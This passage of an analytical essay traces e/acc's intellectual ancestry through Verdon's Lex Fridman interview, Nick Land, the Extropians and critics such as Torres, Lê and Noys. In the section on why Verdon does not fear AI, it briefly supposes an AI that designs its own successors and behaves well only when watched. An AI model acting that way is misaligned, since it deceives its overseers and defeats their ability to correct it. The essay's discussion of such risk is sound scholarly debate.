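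Verdon's view of death is very different from the Extropians'. When Fridman asked whether mortality was a feature or a bug, Verdon answered, "I am for death." He said that a king who never died would be a problem and that immortal companies would become rigid. He wanted longer lives and bigger brains, because the world is getting more complicated and takes longer to understand, but he didn't think he needed "to stick around forever". An Extropian could reply that the problem with an immortal king is that nobody can remove him, which a term limit would solve without requiring anyone to die.

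### Deference and effort

Jezos and Bayeslord use "will of the universe" to mean a physical bias towards civilisations that capture more energy. Land also believed in an impersonal process that doesn't depend on anyone's consent, though he identified it with capital. Max More would object to deferring to any such process, since he had warned his readers that even extropy was not a real force.

Yet Verdon encouraged people to act rather than wait for physics to bring about growth. He said he started the movement because he saw pessimism spreading online in late 2021 and early 2022. He called this pessimism "hyperstitious", using a word the CCRU coined for fictions that make themselves real. He argued that people make decline more likely by expecting it, and growth more likely by expecting it and believing they can contribute. He told listeners they were "far more in control of the future"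 than they thought. The word "hyperstitious" comes from Land's circle, but Verdon's advice is much closer to More's Dynamic Optimism, which also treated hope as a reason to act.

### Markets without a planner

Land and the Extropians both prefer markets to central control, so e/acc's preference for markets is consistent with either origin. One argument in the *Notes* is closer to Land, however. Hayek argued that planners fail because they lack information, but Jezos and Bayeslord claim that officials would fail even with complete information, because any model humans can understand is too simple for a chaotic economy. Their argument leaves open whether a machine with better models could plan successfully.

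Fridman asked Verdon about this possibility, giving the example of an AI that centralises power like a dictator. Verdon replied that if 10,000 employees all reported to one chief executive, even an AI in that job would struggle to combine all their information, and the company would stop whenever the chief executive did. He said layers of managers, each supervising a few people, cope better with faults, as similar arrangements do in quantum computing. This is a good argument for delegation, but it doesn't rule out a single ruler, since a company with layers of managers still has a chief executive.

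Verdon's political demands are more clearly Extropian. He wanted "separation of AI and state", open-source models for every student, and competition between AI companies so that none could dominate. The Extropians would have agreed with all of this. Land had less reason to agree by 2012, when he was recommending that states be run like companies.

### Zombies and stars

Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing. If superintelligent zombies replaced people, the galaxy could be full of activity with nobody conscious of it. Jezos and Bayeslord tell readers not to worry, because zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage". They suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a threshold, through a "simple phase transition", like water freezing.

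A zombie in the philosophers' sense does everything its conscious twin does, so it cannot be at a disadvantage. Jezos and Bayeslord must therefore mean a machine that lacks consciousness and performs worse as a result. Consciousness evolved in animals and may well have helped them, which gives this idea some support. But engineers often find another way to do what an animal does. Aeroplanes, for example, fly faster than birds without flapping their wings. Nobody has shown that a machine must be conscious to plan a war or run a company. Even if conscious machines did outcompete unconscious ones, they might be miserable, or hostile to people.

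Land would not need machines to be conscious, because the desire he described lies in what a system does, whether or not anyone feels it. An Extropian would hope that machines could be conscious, since few people would want to upload themselves into one that felt nothing, but would also want evidence. E/acc is closer to the Extropians here because its founders thought the worry about unfeeling machines deserved an answer. Land also never proposed any stewardship, whereas an early e/acc manifesto, according to Studio Dirt, called for "systems of stewardship" to protect human consciousness and whatever consciousness comes after it.

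Jezos and Bayeslord write that consciousness or intelligence must be "transduced", or converted, into non-biological forms to reach the stars. They promise only that consciousness in general will survive, not that anybody alive today will. Max More wanted to reach the stars himself, while Land would be content for intelligence to go without consciousness. The aim of settling space is too common to show that e/acc came from either of them. Truthdig argues that even e/acc and effective altruism have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

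| E/acc's claim | Land | The Extropians | E/acc is closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence need not stay biological | Accepts, whether or not people survive | Accept, if people make the move themselves | Land |
| People should follow the "will of the universe" | Accepts an impersonal process, but identifies it with capital | Reject, because people choose their own goals | Land on deference, the Extropians on effort |
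| Markets work better than central control | Accepts, because markets free capital from human control | Accept, because markets let people pursue their own aims | Both |
| Conscious minds will outcompete zombies | Has no stake in it | Would welcome it, but want evidence | The Extropians |
| Consciousness should spread to the stars | Accepts the spread of intelligence, conscious or not | Accept, and want to go in person | The Extropians |

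### From "is" to "ought"

Even if physics favours growing civilisations, it doesn't follow that people should help them grow, because, as Hume pointed out, facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated this with a doctor who tells a woman that he could treat her cancer but won't, because it is the "will of the universe" that she should die and return her nitrogen and carbon to the soil. He may be right about the nitrogen and carbon, but that gives her no reason to go without treatment. The example is especially awkward for e/acc because a tumour takes in energy and grows faster than the healthy tissue around it.

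A change of wording in the *Notes* makes the gap harder to notice. Jezos and Bayeslord begin by saying that the universe favours matter that turns free energy into entropy. When they describe what e/acc should do, they write of civilisation turning free energy into "utility" instead. Entropy is a physical quantity, but something has utility only if it is useful to somebody, so they have added a value without arguing for it.

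Fridman asked Verdon whether people should distrust any equation said to sum up civilisation. Verdon replied that people have to obey gravity even if they don't believe in it, and that "thermodynamics is there whether we like it or not". He said e/acc was only pointing out what is true and planning accordingly.

One can read this as engineering advice. An architect who wants a building to stand has to allow for gravity. Likewise, people who want their civilisation to last should make it grow, if growing systems do outlast static ones. Hume could accept this argument, because the "ought" comes from their wish for it to last and not from physics alone.

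But with this reply, e/acc loses the authority it wanted from physics. Gravity affects how an architect builds, but she still decides whether to build a hospital or a prison. If thermodynamics works the same way, people choose their own goals and use physics to reach them, as More would have said. Verdon's law is also less strict than gravity. He called it a statistical statement about the future and said that we are not on "stiff rails". Even if a growing civilisation is more likely to last, it may not include the people who helped it grow.

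In the same conversation, Verdon supplied the missing value judgment. Adaptation had brought people this far, he said, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". He called this e/acc's core thesis. Calling the process good is not a fallacy, but the judgment needs a defence. Verdon suggested that people have a responsibility to extend life because the process produced them. This is a weak reason, because people can owe their existence to something without having a duty to continue it. A man whose grandparents met as war refugees, for example, has no duty to start another war.

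Verdon also proposed a way to measure progress. He thought effective altruists could go wrong by counting pleasure, since people might end up wiring their brains for it or scrolling TikTok forever. He preferred to count energy, which is objective and, he said, hard to game. He used the Kardashev scale, on which a Type I civilisation produces as much power as the earth receives from the sun. That is roughly 9,000 times what humanity uses today, and would take about 300 years to reach if energy use grew by 3 per cent a year. But the measure is easy to game by wasting energy. A city that insulated its houses and halved its heating would also score lower, even though its residents stayed as warm as before.

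### Why Verdon does not fear AI

Verdon's reasons for not fearing AI rely more on markets than on thermodynamics. Fridman asked him about the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over people and could lead to human extinction. Verdon agreed that AIs were evolving, but said customers were doing the selecting, because companies keep running the models people find useful. The market should therefore tame AI, he argued, much as people turned wolves into dogs. He also thought people working with AI would be a powerful combination, and he wasn't sure AI alone would displace it.

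The comparison with dogs works only while people control the breeding. Wolves couldn't design their own pups or behave well only when the breeder was watching, but an AI might. Customers also look after themselves first, as when a family heats its home with coal and the neighbours breathe the smoke. When Fridman objected that markets suffer from poor information and manipulation, Verdon replied that this was why people needed free speech. Free speech would help buyers find out what an AI does, but it wouldn't make them pay for harm to somebody else.

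He doubted that AI would improve in one sudden leap. He expected steady exponential growth, like that of computing power in Moravec's forecast, and thought the laws of physics would eventually limit even that growth. After nearly a decade of using AI to engineer matter, he believed that even a very intelligent machine would need many slow and costly experiments to learn how to build things like nanobots. This contradicts Land's timetable of ever-shorter gaps and is much closer to More's reply to Vinge that a superintelligence would have to wait for slower people and companies.

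Verdon refused to give a "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill all or most people. He said society was too chaotic for anyone to calculate this probability, because small uncertainties grow exponentially. He also said evolution had made people dwell on frightening outcomes. He asked pessimists to describe a chain of events leading to disaster and give each step a probability, and he usually found at least one step very unlikely.

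That is a fair test of a single story, but it can understate the total risk. A chain of five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance, has about a 3 per cent chance of happening, but with ten separate chains like it, the chance that at least one happens is about 27 per cent. Chaos is also a problem for optimists, because if nobody can estimate the chance of disaster, it is hard to see how Verdon could know that the future will be "better and grander statistically".

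His greatest fear was that a few companies and a government would control AI together and use it to oppress everyone else. He pointed out that people have often abused concentrated power, whereas he thought the fear of rogue machines came from films like *The Terminator*. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *what is up with e acc* presents a similar argument as the strongest version of e/acc's position. On this view, AI is unlikely to go rogue, but political opponents are likely to capture the industry through regulation. Someone can believe this and care a great deal about human survival. These arguments would matter little to Land, because they are all meant to reassure people that they will be all right.

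### Successors or servants

E/acc's supporters disagreed about humanity's future from the beginning. In the *Notes*, only "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)" call themselves post-humanists. A later e/acc post, which Fridman read aloud, listed four goals: to harness more energy, increase "human flourishing" through economic and population growth, create artificial general intelligence, and spread humanity beyond the earth. The last goal differed from that of the *Notes*, which was for consciousness or intelligence to reach the stars. Andreessen then promised in his manifesto of October 2023 that people would always be technology's masters.

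Two months later, Verdon took a position between these two. When Fridman asked whether he worried that AI would replace humans, he said that people would most likely augment themselves with AI, while other AIs developed with no tie to biology, and that "both will coexist". He conceded that "we may dilute ourselves", since many workers might be AIs. He also felt a responsibility to the future humans a larger civilisation could support.

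That is a real answer to the charge that Verdon doesn't care about people, but it is a forecast rather than a commitment. In the same answer, he said the world would converge on "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". If that configuration had no people in it, his principle would still favour it. An Extropian would then have to choose people over growth, and Verdon did not say he would.

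Merging with machines offers a way out of a dilemma that Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) had described the month before. The essay says that if AI surpasses people at everything, humanists seem to have only two choices, to try to prevent it or to "lose faith in the human". Verdon hoped people could keep up by merging with machines. Merging works only as long as the human half contributes something. In chess, teams of people and computers used to beat computers playing alone, but the best programs no longer need human help.

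Critics have focused on e/acc's post-humanist side. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accuses the movement of "subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative framed as inevitable". Verdon invited this accusation when he told Fridman that the options were "to grow or die". Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview recorded for the documentary film *Machine God*, also has a chapter called "Accelerate or Die". The accusation is less accurate about supporters who just want useful products and fewer rules. The LessWrong contributor thinks most supporters were political rivals of the AI safety camp who adopted the opposite of whatever it believed. If so, few of them would have held a considered view of humanity's future.

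In 2026 Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had tried to make e/acc safer by proposing a variant called d/acc. Verdon described d/acc in 2023 as a middle way between e/acc and AI safety. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarises it as accelerating more carefully, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (April 2026) presents the debate as one about whether AI progress can or should be steered. The Extropians thought people should direct their own transformation, so Buterin's position is closer to theirs than Verdon's is.

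## What do the founders, Land and former Extropians say about the ancestry?

Guillaume Verdon says that e/acc came out of physics. In an almost three-hour conversation with Lex Fridman in December 2023, he mentioned neither Nick Land nor the Extropians, though he used several of Land's favourite words and talked at length about his company, Extropic. Land discussed accelerationism and his own reputation in Silicon Valley in two interviews in autumn 2025, but e/acc did not come up in either. Giulio Prisco, an Extropian since the 1990s, made the warmest claim of kinship, writing that e/acc gave him "similar vibes".

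### Verdon's route through physics

In the founders' first statement about e/acc's origins, a tweet of May 2022, Jezos credited a corner of Twitter but no thinker. Verdon gave a fuller account on the Lex Fridman Podcast. As a child he wanted to find a theory of everything, which led him to study black holes and then to build software for quantum computers. After about eight years in quantum computing, he decided that he had looked for answers in the very large and the very small but missed the scales in between, where living things are and where thermodynamics is the physics that matters most. Towards the end of his time at Alphabet, Google's parent company, he began applying thermodynamics to societies and economies, and he opened an anonymous account to try out the results. He described the *Notes* of July 2022 as part of that experiment.

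Verdon had reasons to tell the story this way in December 2023. Reporters had just contacted his investors, and his company had announced $14.1 million in funding. A chief executive in that position might well prefer to be associated with Jeremy England than with a neoreactionary philosopher. But the *Notes* had opened with England seventeen months earlier, before the public knew who Jezos was, so Verdon did not invent the physics afterwards to look respectable.

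His account explains why e/acc's writers talk about free energy, but not why they call themselves accelerationists or where they found the phrase "technocapital singularity". It might explain how he came to see capitalism as a form of intelligence, because he told Fridman that companies resemble "mixture of experts" models, neural networks in which a router sends each input to the specialised parts best suited to it. A company likewise passes each task to the people who can do it, and trade coordinates the companies. A machine-learning engineer could reach Land's conclusion from this comparison without reading Land. But Verdon made the comparison in 2023, and the footnote in the *Notes* had credited Land with the conclusion in 2022, so the comparison may illustrate an idea Verdon already had.

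Verdon also said that he was reacting against pessimism about technology. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale introduced him to listeners as the founder of a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements". Bayeslord has said that Nick Bostrom's paper on dangerous inventions alarmed him into action. These statements explain why the two men wanted a movement in 2022, but not why they built it from these particular ideas.

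Bayeslord also disagrees with Land about alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want. The New Atlantis quotes him telling followers to stop tweeting that e/acc opposes alignment work. "On the contrary, we think reliability engineering is valuable work," he wrote. Land sees such work as another attempt by the Human Security System to stay in charge. Bayeslord could have read all of *Fanged Noumena* and still disagreed, so the remark is evidence of what he believes but not of what he has read.

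### How seriously to take a joke

It is hard to know how literally to take e/acc's founders because they were often joking. Verdon told Fridman that the movement grew quickly early on because critics found it hard to argue with a cartoon frog. He and his friends hid what they considered deep truths inside jokes, and they enjoyed leaving people unsure whether they were serious. In Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, published the same month, he said of ideologies in the age of social media that "you've got to engineer it to be viral".

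People who think like this might name an ancestor because the name will spread, and Land, with his stories of demons and amphetamines, would be a good choice. But it is hard to believe they named him for that reason in 2022, because a footnote at the bottom of a list about thermodynamics is a poor place to put a name they wanted to spread.

Jezos was also a character. Verdon said that in the early days he would take his own thoughts and push them "to a bit more extreme", though by 2023 he felt that the two identities had merged. Jezos may therefore have been exaggerating Verdon's beliefs when he called himself a cosmic post-humanist in 2022. Verdon's long statements under his own name are probably a better guide to his views, but he made them after the movement had become famous, when he'd had plenty of time to tidy up the story.

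### Whose words does he credit?

Verdon attributed "idea suppression complex" to the podcaster Eric Weinstein, "Software 2.0" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and "mind virus" to Elon Musk. But he credited nobody for "techno-capital", "hyperstitious" or "deterritorialization". He may have been avoiding Land's name, or he may have thought everybody used these words.

The second explanation fits "hyperstitious" well. Fridman picked up the word and explained it to listeners, also without mentioning Land. He and Verdon both used it to mean only a self-fulfilling prophecy, as in Verdon's example of a hopeful founder who works harder because she believes in her company. Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, a profile based on an interview, explains Land's much stranger view that fictions can make themselves real because they come from the future in the first place.

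The meaning of "techno-capital" had changed too. Verdon told Fridman that e/acc's goal was for the "human techno-capital memetic machine" to become aware of itself and engineer its own growth. When Fridman asked him to define each word, he said that people, technology, capital and memes all act on one another. In "Machinic Desire", technocapital guides living things towards their replacement. Verdon included humans in the machine's name and told listeners they could harness it for their own good and other people's. He also called it the "techno-capital machine", as Andreessen had in his manifesto two months earlier, so he could have taken the phrase from Andreessen, who admired him.

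"Deterritorialization" is the best evidence of the three. It is Deleuze and Guattari's term for the loosening of old ties, and Verdon used it in roughly that sense. He wanted people to be free to leave e/acc and start rival versions, so that it would not become a cult. A physicist is unlikely to learn this word at work, and it is hard to see how he could have got it from the Extropians. He had probably read Land, or Deleuze and Guattari, or spent time online with people who had. He did not tell Fridman which of these it was, or when it happened.

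### The name "Extropic"

The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, is the strongest apparent link between e/acc's founder and the Extropians. When Fridman brought up the name, Verdon confirmed it and said the company works on AI based on thermodynamics. He didn't explain the name, either then or when he later described why he had started the company. Quantum computers need extreme protection from noise, the random jiggling of the physical world, and he had come to think that this protection took too many resources. He wanted to build a computer that would use thermodynamic processes instead.

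The word "extropy" suits Verdon's company even if he had never heard of Max More. Tom Bell came to it from the study of entropy and information, as Verdon could have. Writing under his list name, T0Morrow, Bell took care not to claim that he was the first to coin it. The Lifeboat Foundation says the word had appeared in an academic book on cryogenics in 1967 and in another on cybernetics in 1978. If the word was formed independently all three times, Verdon could have formed it independently too.

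I still think Verdon had probably met the word "extropy" somewhere. A physicist who only wanted a name for order extracted from noise might have been expected to start from "negentropy", the established scientific term. But by 2022 he could have found "extropy" among More's followers, in Land's blog post of that title or in three decades of transhumanist writing online, and liked it without knowing its history.

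Verdon founded Extropic at about the same time as he wrote the *Notes*, and he worked hard to keep the two apart. Until *Forbes* connected them, nobody outside his circle could have taken the company's name as a comment on e/acc, so he didn't choose it to tell the public where e/acc came from. The name is a word associated with the Extropians, but the phrase he used publicly, under a pseudonym, was Land's.

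Verdon's opinions don't make him an Extropian either. In the same conversation he said he was "for death", which the Extropians wanted to abolish. He also said that e/acc was "pushing for entropy, novelty, disruption", and the Extropians had named themselves after the opposite of entropy. This second difference is smaller than it sounds, because Verdon used "entropy" to mean variety and experiment, and Max More favoured both.

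### An old Extropian approves

Giulio Prisco wrote in his newsletter, Turing Church, in early December 2023 that he had looked for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and found none. He had called himself an Extropian since discovering extropy in the 1990s, when he remembered his mind going "on fire". He thought e/acc was mostly about AI for the moment, but really about everything the Extropian mailing lists used to discuss, including nanotechnology, uploading, cryptocurrency and the settlement of space.

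Prisco's approval is good evidence that e/acc appealed to at least one Extropian, but weak evidence that it came from the Extropians, because he was describing how it made him feel, not how its founders arrived at it. He also readily sees movements as related. He considers himself a cosmist and a follower of the Italian Futurists, and he sees extropy, futurism and cosmism as expressions of one spirit, with e/acc as the latest.

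This veteran Extropian was in a good position to claim that Verdon had named his company, Extropic AI, after the Extropians, but he never suggested it. He mentioned the company twice in the same newsletter in which he reminisced about extropy, and he quoted its funding announcement with interest. He did point out that the original version of the *Notes* referred to Land, the only ancestor he found in e/acc's own writings.

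Prisco quoted the passage in which Jezos and Bayeslord contrast e/acc with transhumanism, and he mostly agreed with it. He thought that minds would eventually have to leave biology behind, though he wanted human beings to settle the solar system first. He also agreed that people should align themselves with the "will of the universe", a view More would not have shared. His one doubt was about the science, because he expected that explaining life and consciousness would take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

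About three weeks later, Fridman released his conversation with Verdon, so Prisco had given his verdict before he could hear e/acc's founder defend mortality. Hearing it might not have changed his mind, since he likes that people can adopt e/acc and change the parts they dislike. But that freedom also makes e/acc easy to join, and an Extropian can feel at home in it by adding the goal of longer lives himself.

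Prisco also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written widely on the long-term future, from a *Financial Times* podcast. Sandberg recalled the mailing list as a meeting place for "bright, bickering types" and said that its discussions had a lasting influence on today's technology. His claim, which is not about e/acc, is broader than Prisco's but in one respect easier to defend, because Hal Finney and Nick Szabo were present when cryptocurrency began.

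Admirers of the Warwick group were less welcoming. Xenogothic, whose thinking owes much to the CCRU and something to Land's early work, called e/acc embarrassing that same month. He was judging whether e/acc was worthy of that tradition, and it may still descend from the tradition even if it falls short.

### Land on his supposed heirs

Land was poorly placed to respond to the new movement when it appeared. According to Wikipedia, his blog Xenosystems went offline in 2022, and he stayed off social media for part of that year. By the time of his 2025 interviews, Andreessen had named him as a patron saint, and journalists wanted to know what he thought of his followers.

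Sobchak asked Land what accelerationism could teach people about the present. He described an apocalyptic atmosphere and structures falling apart faster than anyone could keep up with. "The acceleration isn't progress," he said. "It's a kind of entropy with speed attached." He also declined to call himself an optimist or a pessimist because, he said, these are emotional categories. Verdon had told Fridman that he wanted to engineer "a movement of viral optimism". Land was speaking mainly about politics and culture, so he was not answering Verdon, but he did not endorse e/acc's optimistic mood.

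In October 2025 Conrad Flynn, a podcaster interested in the occult, told Tucker Carlson's large audience that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley". About a week later, *Compact* asked Land directly about his influence. He said he had "no idea" whether Flynn's claim was true and was not in regular contact with anyone there. Land could have claimed credit for the AI boom but didn't. His answer makes it unlikely that he was advising e/acc's founders at the time, though it doesn't show who had read him.

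Land then said that Flynn and Carlson had the direction of influence backwards. They imagined that he had had a "wacky, drug-fueled thought" that later reached Silicon Valley, but he thought it had come back to him from the future. If so, it hardly matters who read whom. Without the time travel, Land is saying that he and the engineers resemble each other because the same process is driving them both, not because either side inherited its ideas from the other. But he offers no way to check this, and the same explanation would fit any two people who agreed about machines.

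The same profile contains evidence of a possible, more ordinary common source, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine. Around 1994 Land reviewed Kelly's *Out of Control*, a book about self-organising systems, and he now sums up the idea he found in it as "everything happens bottom-up". Kelly later spoke at an Extropian conference, and both he and Land ended up on Andreessen's list of saints. Verdon's dislike of central control could have come directly from Kelly or through Kelly's readers in either camp.

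In his conversation with Lê, Land came closest to saying how he would judge a movement like e/acc. He was discussing some unusual American communists who want to speed up capitalism because they expect it to make human labour unnecessary and give everyone free time. Land doubts their theory, but he said that if they recommend acceleration, "then I'm your brother", even though they expect a different outcome than he does. By that test, Verdon and Andreessen are his brothers too. But passing it doesn't show that they got their ideas from Land, because the test is about what people recommend, and even a communist who had never heard of him could pass.

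Land treats his own intellectual ancestors in much the same way. He told Lê that he had learned a lot from Deleuze and Guattari but that they had "absolutely zero authority" over him, and that he loved them only insofar as they were accelerationists. Few people doubt that Land descends from Deleuze and Guattari, even though he dropped half of what they said about capitalism. E/acc's cheerfulness about the human future therefore doesn't by itself rule out descent from Land.

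### The party in San Francisco

In February 2026 Land visited San Francisco, and Wolf Tivy, the founder of *Palladium* magazine, gave a party for him. The invitation was titled "Nick Land Acknowledgement", a joke about the statements some American institutions make to recognise the Indigenous people whose land they occupy. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes an alcohol-free party in a packed mansion, with small children crawling around Land and blue balloons shaped like the number 333, which occultists associate with a demon of dispersion. The reporter heard that the house belonged to David Holz, who runs the AI image company Midjourney. Guests included the musician Grimes and Max Novendstern, who co-founded the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin with Sam Altman.

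Land took questions for about an hour, on subjects including Calvinism, the idea that we live in a simulation, and the inevitability of human death. Curtis Yarvin then joined him on stage. When a guest asked how the Dark Enlightenment had changed, Land said he still thought Yarvin's model of states run as companies was "completely unsurpassed", though he did not expect to see it soon. Later, by a fire outside, he and Grimes had the exchange that the *New Yorker* reported.

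Land had described a gentler near future on podcasts the year before. The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* quotes him predicting that people would confide in machines as therapists and that families would buy robots to look after elderly relatives. The thought that customers will choose helpful machines reassures Verdon but not Land. On another podcast that autumn, Land still expected any advanced AI to have Omohundro's drives.

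*VICE* names no founder of e/acc among the guests. Its reporter listed only the people he recognised or met, so Verdon or Bayeslord could have been in the crowd. Grimes, at least, had dealt with both sides. In March 2023 she had joined a Twitter discussion with e/acc's founders and, according to The New Atlantis, warned them that they were "freaking people out".

If Verdon had been at this party, it would have shown that he admired Land in 2026, nearly four years after the first e/acc tweet. Never having met Land would be weak evidence against Land's influence on him, because Land built "The Dark Enlightenment" on Yarvin's blog in 2012 and didn't meet Yarvin until this party.

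## How do historians and critics draw the line of descent?

In a November 2023 essay for Palladium, more than two years before he hosted Land at a party in San Francisco, Wolf Tivy called Land's worldview "the solid rock at the foundation of the whole AI accelerationist phenomenon". Some other writers trace e/acc to the Extropians, some say it misunderstands Land, and some treat the two 1990s groups as related from the start. Evidence could settle the disagreements about who read whom, but others are about definitions, such as whether a movement that reverses an idea has inherited it.

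### Land as the foundation

Tivy once told Land that people needed to keep the economic system serving human purposes, and Land politely called him a monkey socialist. Tivy later decided that Land had been mostly right. He now thinks nobody has answered Land's argument that competition will push people aside, and that anyone who takes AI seriously has to address it.

This makes Land the foundation in a logical sense. Accelerationists would have to fall back on his arguments if a capable opponent pressed them, but they didn't necessarily get their views from him. Children learn to add without studying the axioms that Giuseppe Peano published in 1889, even though their addition relies on those axioms in the same logical sense.

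Tivy's evidence about the movement itself comes from conversations. When he asked accelerationists how anyone would control AI, he found two camps. Optimists told him that technology had always been good for people and that AI would be the best technology yet. Those he calls honest extinctionists thought technology had benefited humans only because humans had a monopoly on intelligence, which AI would end. The second camp agrees with Land, though Tivy doesn't report whether its members had read him. Tivy concedes that e/acc as a whole is not "clear-minded" and that many supporters treat superhuman AI as a political totem.

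Tivy also met a start-up founder who said he was on humanity's side but had put algorithms in charge of important decisions because politicians and judges can be corrupted. Tivy calls this orthodox accelerationist practice, but he remembers hearing the same ideas in civics lessons twenty years earlier and says they were established principles of government two centuries ago. If so, the example shows that Land described the founder's culture well, but not that he influenced it.

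Other sources make the claim with less argument. Breland's *Mother Jones* article *Merchants of Death* (2024) traces e/acc's origins to Land's writings. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines accelerationism as the view that the only way out of the problems of capitalism and technology is through them, and presents e/acc as its Silicon Valley form. But the e/acc beliefs the paper lists include that everything good comes from growth and that free markets are the best way to organise a technological society. People who believe this don't see capitalism as something to get out of, so e/acc hardly fits the paper's definition.

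### Extropianism, updated

The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter enormously. In a 2024 paper summarised by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Torres and Gebru argue that much of the motive for building human-level AI goes back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

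Torres applied the idea to e/acc in Truthdig, calling the movement "an updated version of Extropianism" and saying it had only "some connection" to Land. Torres cites the name Extropic and Giulio Prisco's feeling of kinship, but neither shows what Verdon had read. Torres also cites Andreessen's claim that preventing a life-saving AI amounts to murder, which Torres sees as drawing on More's Proactionary Principle. The arguments are similar, but Andreessen could have found his elsewhere. Milton Friedman, one of his "patron saints", complained in 1973 that American drug regulators had every reason to fear approving a dangerous medicine and little reason to fear delaying a good one.

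Torres makes one factual error, tracing e/acc's "technocapital singularity" to the transhumanist idea of the Singularity, which explains only the second word. Land was using the whole phrase by 1994, and the word "technocapital" suggests his influence.

Torres is more persuasive about e/acc's similarity to effective altruism, and would put the two about an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies. Verdon defined "effective" as finding the actions with the highest impact on the growth of civilisation, which closely follows effective altruism's own language. William MacAskill, one of that movement's founders, has written that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. As Torres says, e/acc wants to maximise energy use and effective altruism wants to maximise value. Max More wanted individuals to pursue their own goals, and judged an economy by whether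 it let them. E/acc therefore seems more likely to have picked up the habit of maximising from effective altruism, which it mocks, than from the Extropians.

Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym groups opponents together. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, whereas Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two men share some assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant would see similar common ground between Republicans and Democrats. But people who share the premises of a debate don't necessarily share an ideology, and an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist.

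Torres calls the quarrel a family dispute. Brennan's objection does not rule out a shared ancestry, because opponents often have common origins. Lutherans and Jesuits, for example, both came out of medieval Catholicism. But the claim needs evidence that both sides belong to the family. There is plenty for Yudkowsky, who was an Extropian and whose institute, as Torres notes, set out in 2000 to accelerate progress towards AI. No comparable record exists for Verdon. He could have learned the shared premises from his opponents, since anyone who argued with LessWrong users in 2022 would soon have discussed superintelligence and the settlement of galaxies.

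Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* reports that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList", which, taken literally, claims an ancestry that includes Extropianism. Hostile critics had invented the word, so he was more likely teasing them than reporting what he had read.

### Misunderstanding or disagreement?

Vincent Lê thinks nearly everyone who now uses the word "accelerationism" has lost Land's meaning. In *The no-human future*, he describes two popular versions. White supremacists, including the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, want to hasten the collapse of society and build an ethnostate. E/acc's supporters expect technology to lift humanity to something near paradise. "Both have it wrong", Lê writes, because Land's philosophy was about human extinction. A history of the movement in the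 magazine *The Latecomer* also separates Land from the optimists, classing his view as a form of ultra-doomerism. The label fits his forecast, which is at least as bleak for people as Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't reflect that Land takes pleasure in the future he predicts.

Lê says that many later accelerationists profoundly misunderstood Land, but people can misunderstand only ideas they have encountered. He quotes Andreessen's promise that the techno-capital machine "works for us", which is clearly not Land's view, but this shows disagreement rather than misunderstanding. He gives no sign that the Christchurch murderer had encountered Land's ideas. Jezos and Bayeslord had encountered at least one, since their footnote correctly credits Land with treating capitalism as a form of intelligence, but they drew a more cheerful conclusion from it than he did.

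Verdon's use of "hyperstitious" for self-fulfilling beliefs may also be closer to Land's than it looks. Land's version usually involves fictions arriving from the future. But *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) quotes a plainer statement from 2015, in which Land wrote that capitalist economies are extremely sensitive to hyperstition and that in them "confidence acts as an effective tonic". Verdon's example of the hopeful founder fits that statement well.

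Noys, who gave accelerationism its name, sees the same reversal as Lê but still counts e/acc as an heir. William Gibson's novels present corporations that become living, thinking beings as a nightmare, and Noys says e/acc turns that nightmare into a promise. He takes the movement as a sign that right accelerationism is still strong. He and Lê disagree about what counts as inheritance, so agreeing on how to read the *Notes* would not settle their dispute.

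Historians of philosophy usually side with Noys in such cases. For example, they count Hegel among Marx's main sources, even though Marx said he had found Hegel's dialectic standing on its head and had turned it the right way up.

But Marx had studied Hegel closely, and the comparison helps only where somebody has shown that the later writer knew the earlier one's work. Noys's example is a poor test of that because Land had read Gibson too, and an engineer who grew up on *Neuromancer* could have recast its thinking corporations as a good thing without reading *Fanged Noumena*.

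Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since critics of Silicon Valley gain by tying it to a far-right philosopher, and admirers of the older accelerationist tradition would rather keep e/acc out of it. Xenogothic, for example, called e/acc "rubbish" while declaring a continuing commitment to accelerationism in the same post.

### Cousins

Evans (2025), in *Accelerationism, AI and Dark MAGA*, calls accelerationism "the British cousin of the Californian philosophy of Extropianism". Evans says the two share anarchic libertarianism, a worship of technology, and an expectation of a sudden leap beyond the human. The British side was much darker. Californian transhumanists imagined brilliant, even spiritual, machines, while Evans thinks Land wanted to destroy consciousness and leave machines whirring in a lifeless universe. Evans offers this reading of Land as a personal impression, and it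 is hard to reconcile with Land's enthusiasm for intelligence.

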